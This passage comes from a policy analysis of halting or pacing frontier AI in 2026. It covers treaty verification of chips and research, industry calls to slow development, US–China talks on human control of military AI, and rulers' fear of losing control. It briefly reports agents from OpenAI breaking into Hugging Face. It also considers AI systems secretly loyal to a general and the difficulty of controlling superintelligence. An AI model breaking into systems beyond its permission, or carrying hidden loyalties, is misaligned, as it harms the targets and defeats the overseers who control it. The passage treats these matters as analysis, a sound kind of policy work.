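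A government that hid chips on a large scale would threaten an agreement to stop. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors miss 1 per cent of them. Those 100,000 chips, working together, could do 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^25 in three days. In one place, they would use as much electricity as a small city. The government could spread them out to avoid notice, but training would be slower. Inspectors would need factory records to estimate how many chips were missing, and satellites and informers to look for them.

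They would also have to check what declared chips were doing, since a data centre can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Research is even harder to police, because a mathematician needs little equipment to work on a more efficient training method, and her result could make the limit on computing too high. Scher and colleagues propose legal bans and several kinds of checks on researchers, but they accept that better methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

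An AI treaty would be easier to verify than the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, because a large training run needs far more visible equipment than a germ laboratory. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computing. Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is cheating, but they can't make either government want to stop. The proposal therefore doesn't answer Hendrycks and colleagues' other objection, that generals want the dangerous abilities.

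### The companies' calls and Trump's answer

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the development of frontier AI. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general idea and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

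Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, implying in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because a company could delay its own model, as Meta had. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried in an essay of 22 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, and that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path".

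These calls fall well short of the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Amodei wanted to control the pace, and outside evaluators can find dangers without having the power to stop work. The companies also benefit from a slowdown that applies to all of them, since each could be more careful without losing customers. That helps explain why they wanted coordination instead of slowing down alone, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

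Trump refused to slow AI development. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anything control or stifle the technology.

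His position is compatible with voluntary measures such as the White House accord, and the Super Intelligence Force may yet recommend more, but it is hard to reconcile with a treaty that limits training. Evaluators inside American companies wouldn't replace such a treaty, because the Chinese government has no particular reason to believe evaluators whom those companies invited in.

### The US–China dialogue

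The two governments nevertheless held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the governments said they would continue to discuss AI's risks and benefits and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

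Bessent described the American aims on 10 November, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them, and he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. An incident channel could help prevent them. If agents from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it. The channel would make an accidental conflict less likely but would not slow either country's research.

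Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

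It is broader than Joe Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi Jinping, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a general could satisfy it by approving a whole campaign once and then letting machines choose every target.

Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides also still had to settle the details of the incident channel. They had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, suggests that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both articles came out too early to report whether the round took place or what it produced. By 24 November, the dialogue had produced a promise to share warnings and a spoken understanding about military decisions,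 but no known limit on what either country could build.

### Rulers who fear the same thing

Governments usually enter talks on limiting AI as rivals, but their leaders may share a fear of being replaced, either by AI itself or by someone at home who controls it. An agreement would make it safer to act on that fear, because each leader could restrict AI in their own country without falling behind others.

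Even a modest fear of being overthrown at home can change a ruler's choice. In the earlier game between two states, a state with a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI system wanted to build it whether or not its rival built one. Suppose its ruler thinks that if he wins the race, somebody at home may use the system to overthrow him, which he considers as bad as losing control of it. If he puts that chance above about 11 per cent, he would rather hold back as long as his rival does too. If his rival is building, he holds back only if he puts the chance above 40 per cent. Between those figures, he wants an agreement to stop but needs proof that his rival is keeping it.

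European monarchs cooperated for a similar reason after the French Revolution. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I sent an army into Hungary to help the Habsburg emperor put down a revolt, which he feared might spread if it succeeded. Five years later, during the Crimean War, Austria threatened to join Nicholas's enemies because its interests in the Balkans outweighed the two rulers' shared fear of revolution.

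Trump and Xi may not share the fear equally. Trump's term ends in January 2029 whatever happens to AI, but China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi can hope to stay much longer. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An agreement that depended on the two men personally might end when either of them leaves office.

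Their statements about AI so far show more clearly that they want to keep it obedient than that they want to stop it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". A ruler who plans to fill his army with obedient machines could say the same. He might also be more frightened than he sounds, because admitting that he fears his own officers could make them wonder why.

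Such a ruler would have to let his rival's inspectors into his most secret laboratories, where they might steal what they saw. But they could also tell him what his own people were building, which he might not learn from anyone else. If they warned him that a system was secretly loyal to one of his generals, he would have to decide whether to believe them or the general.
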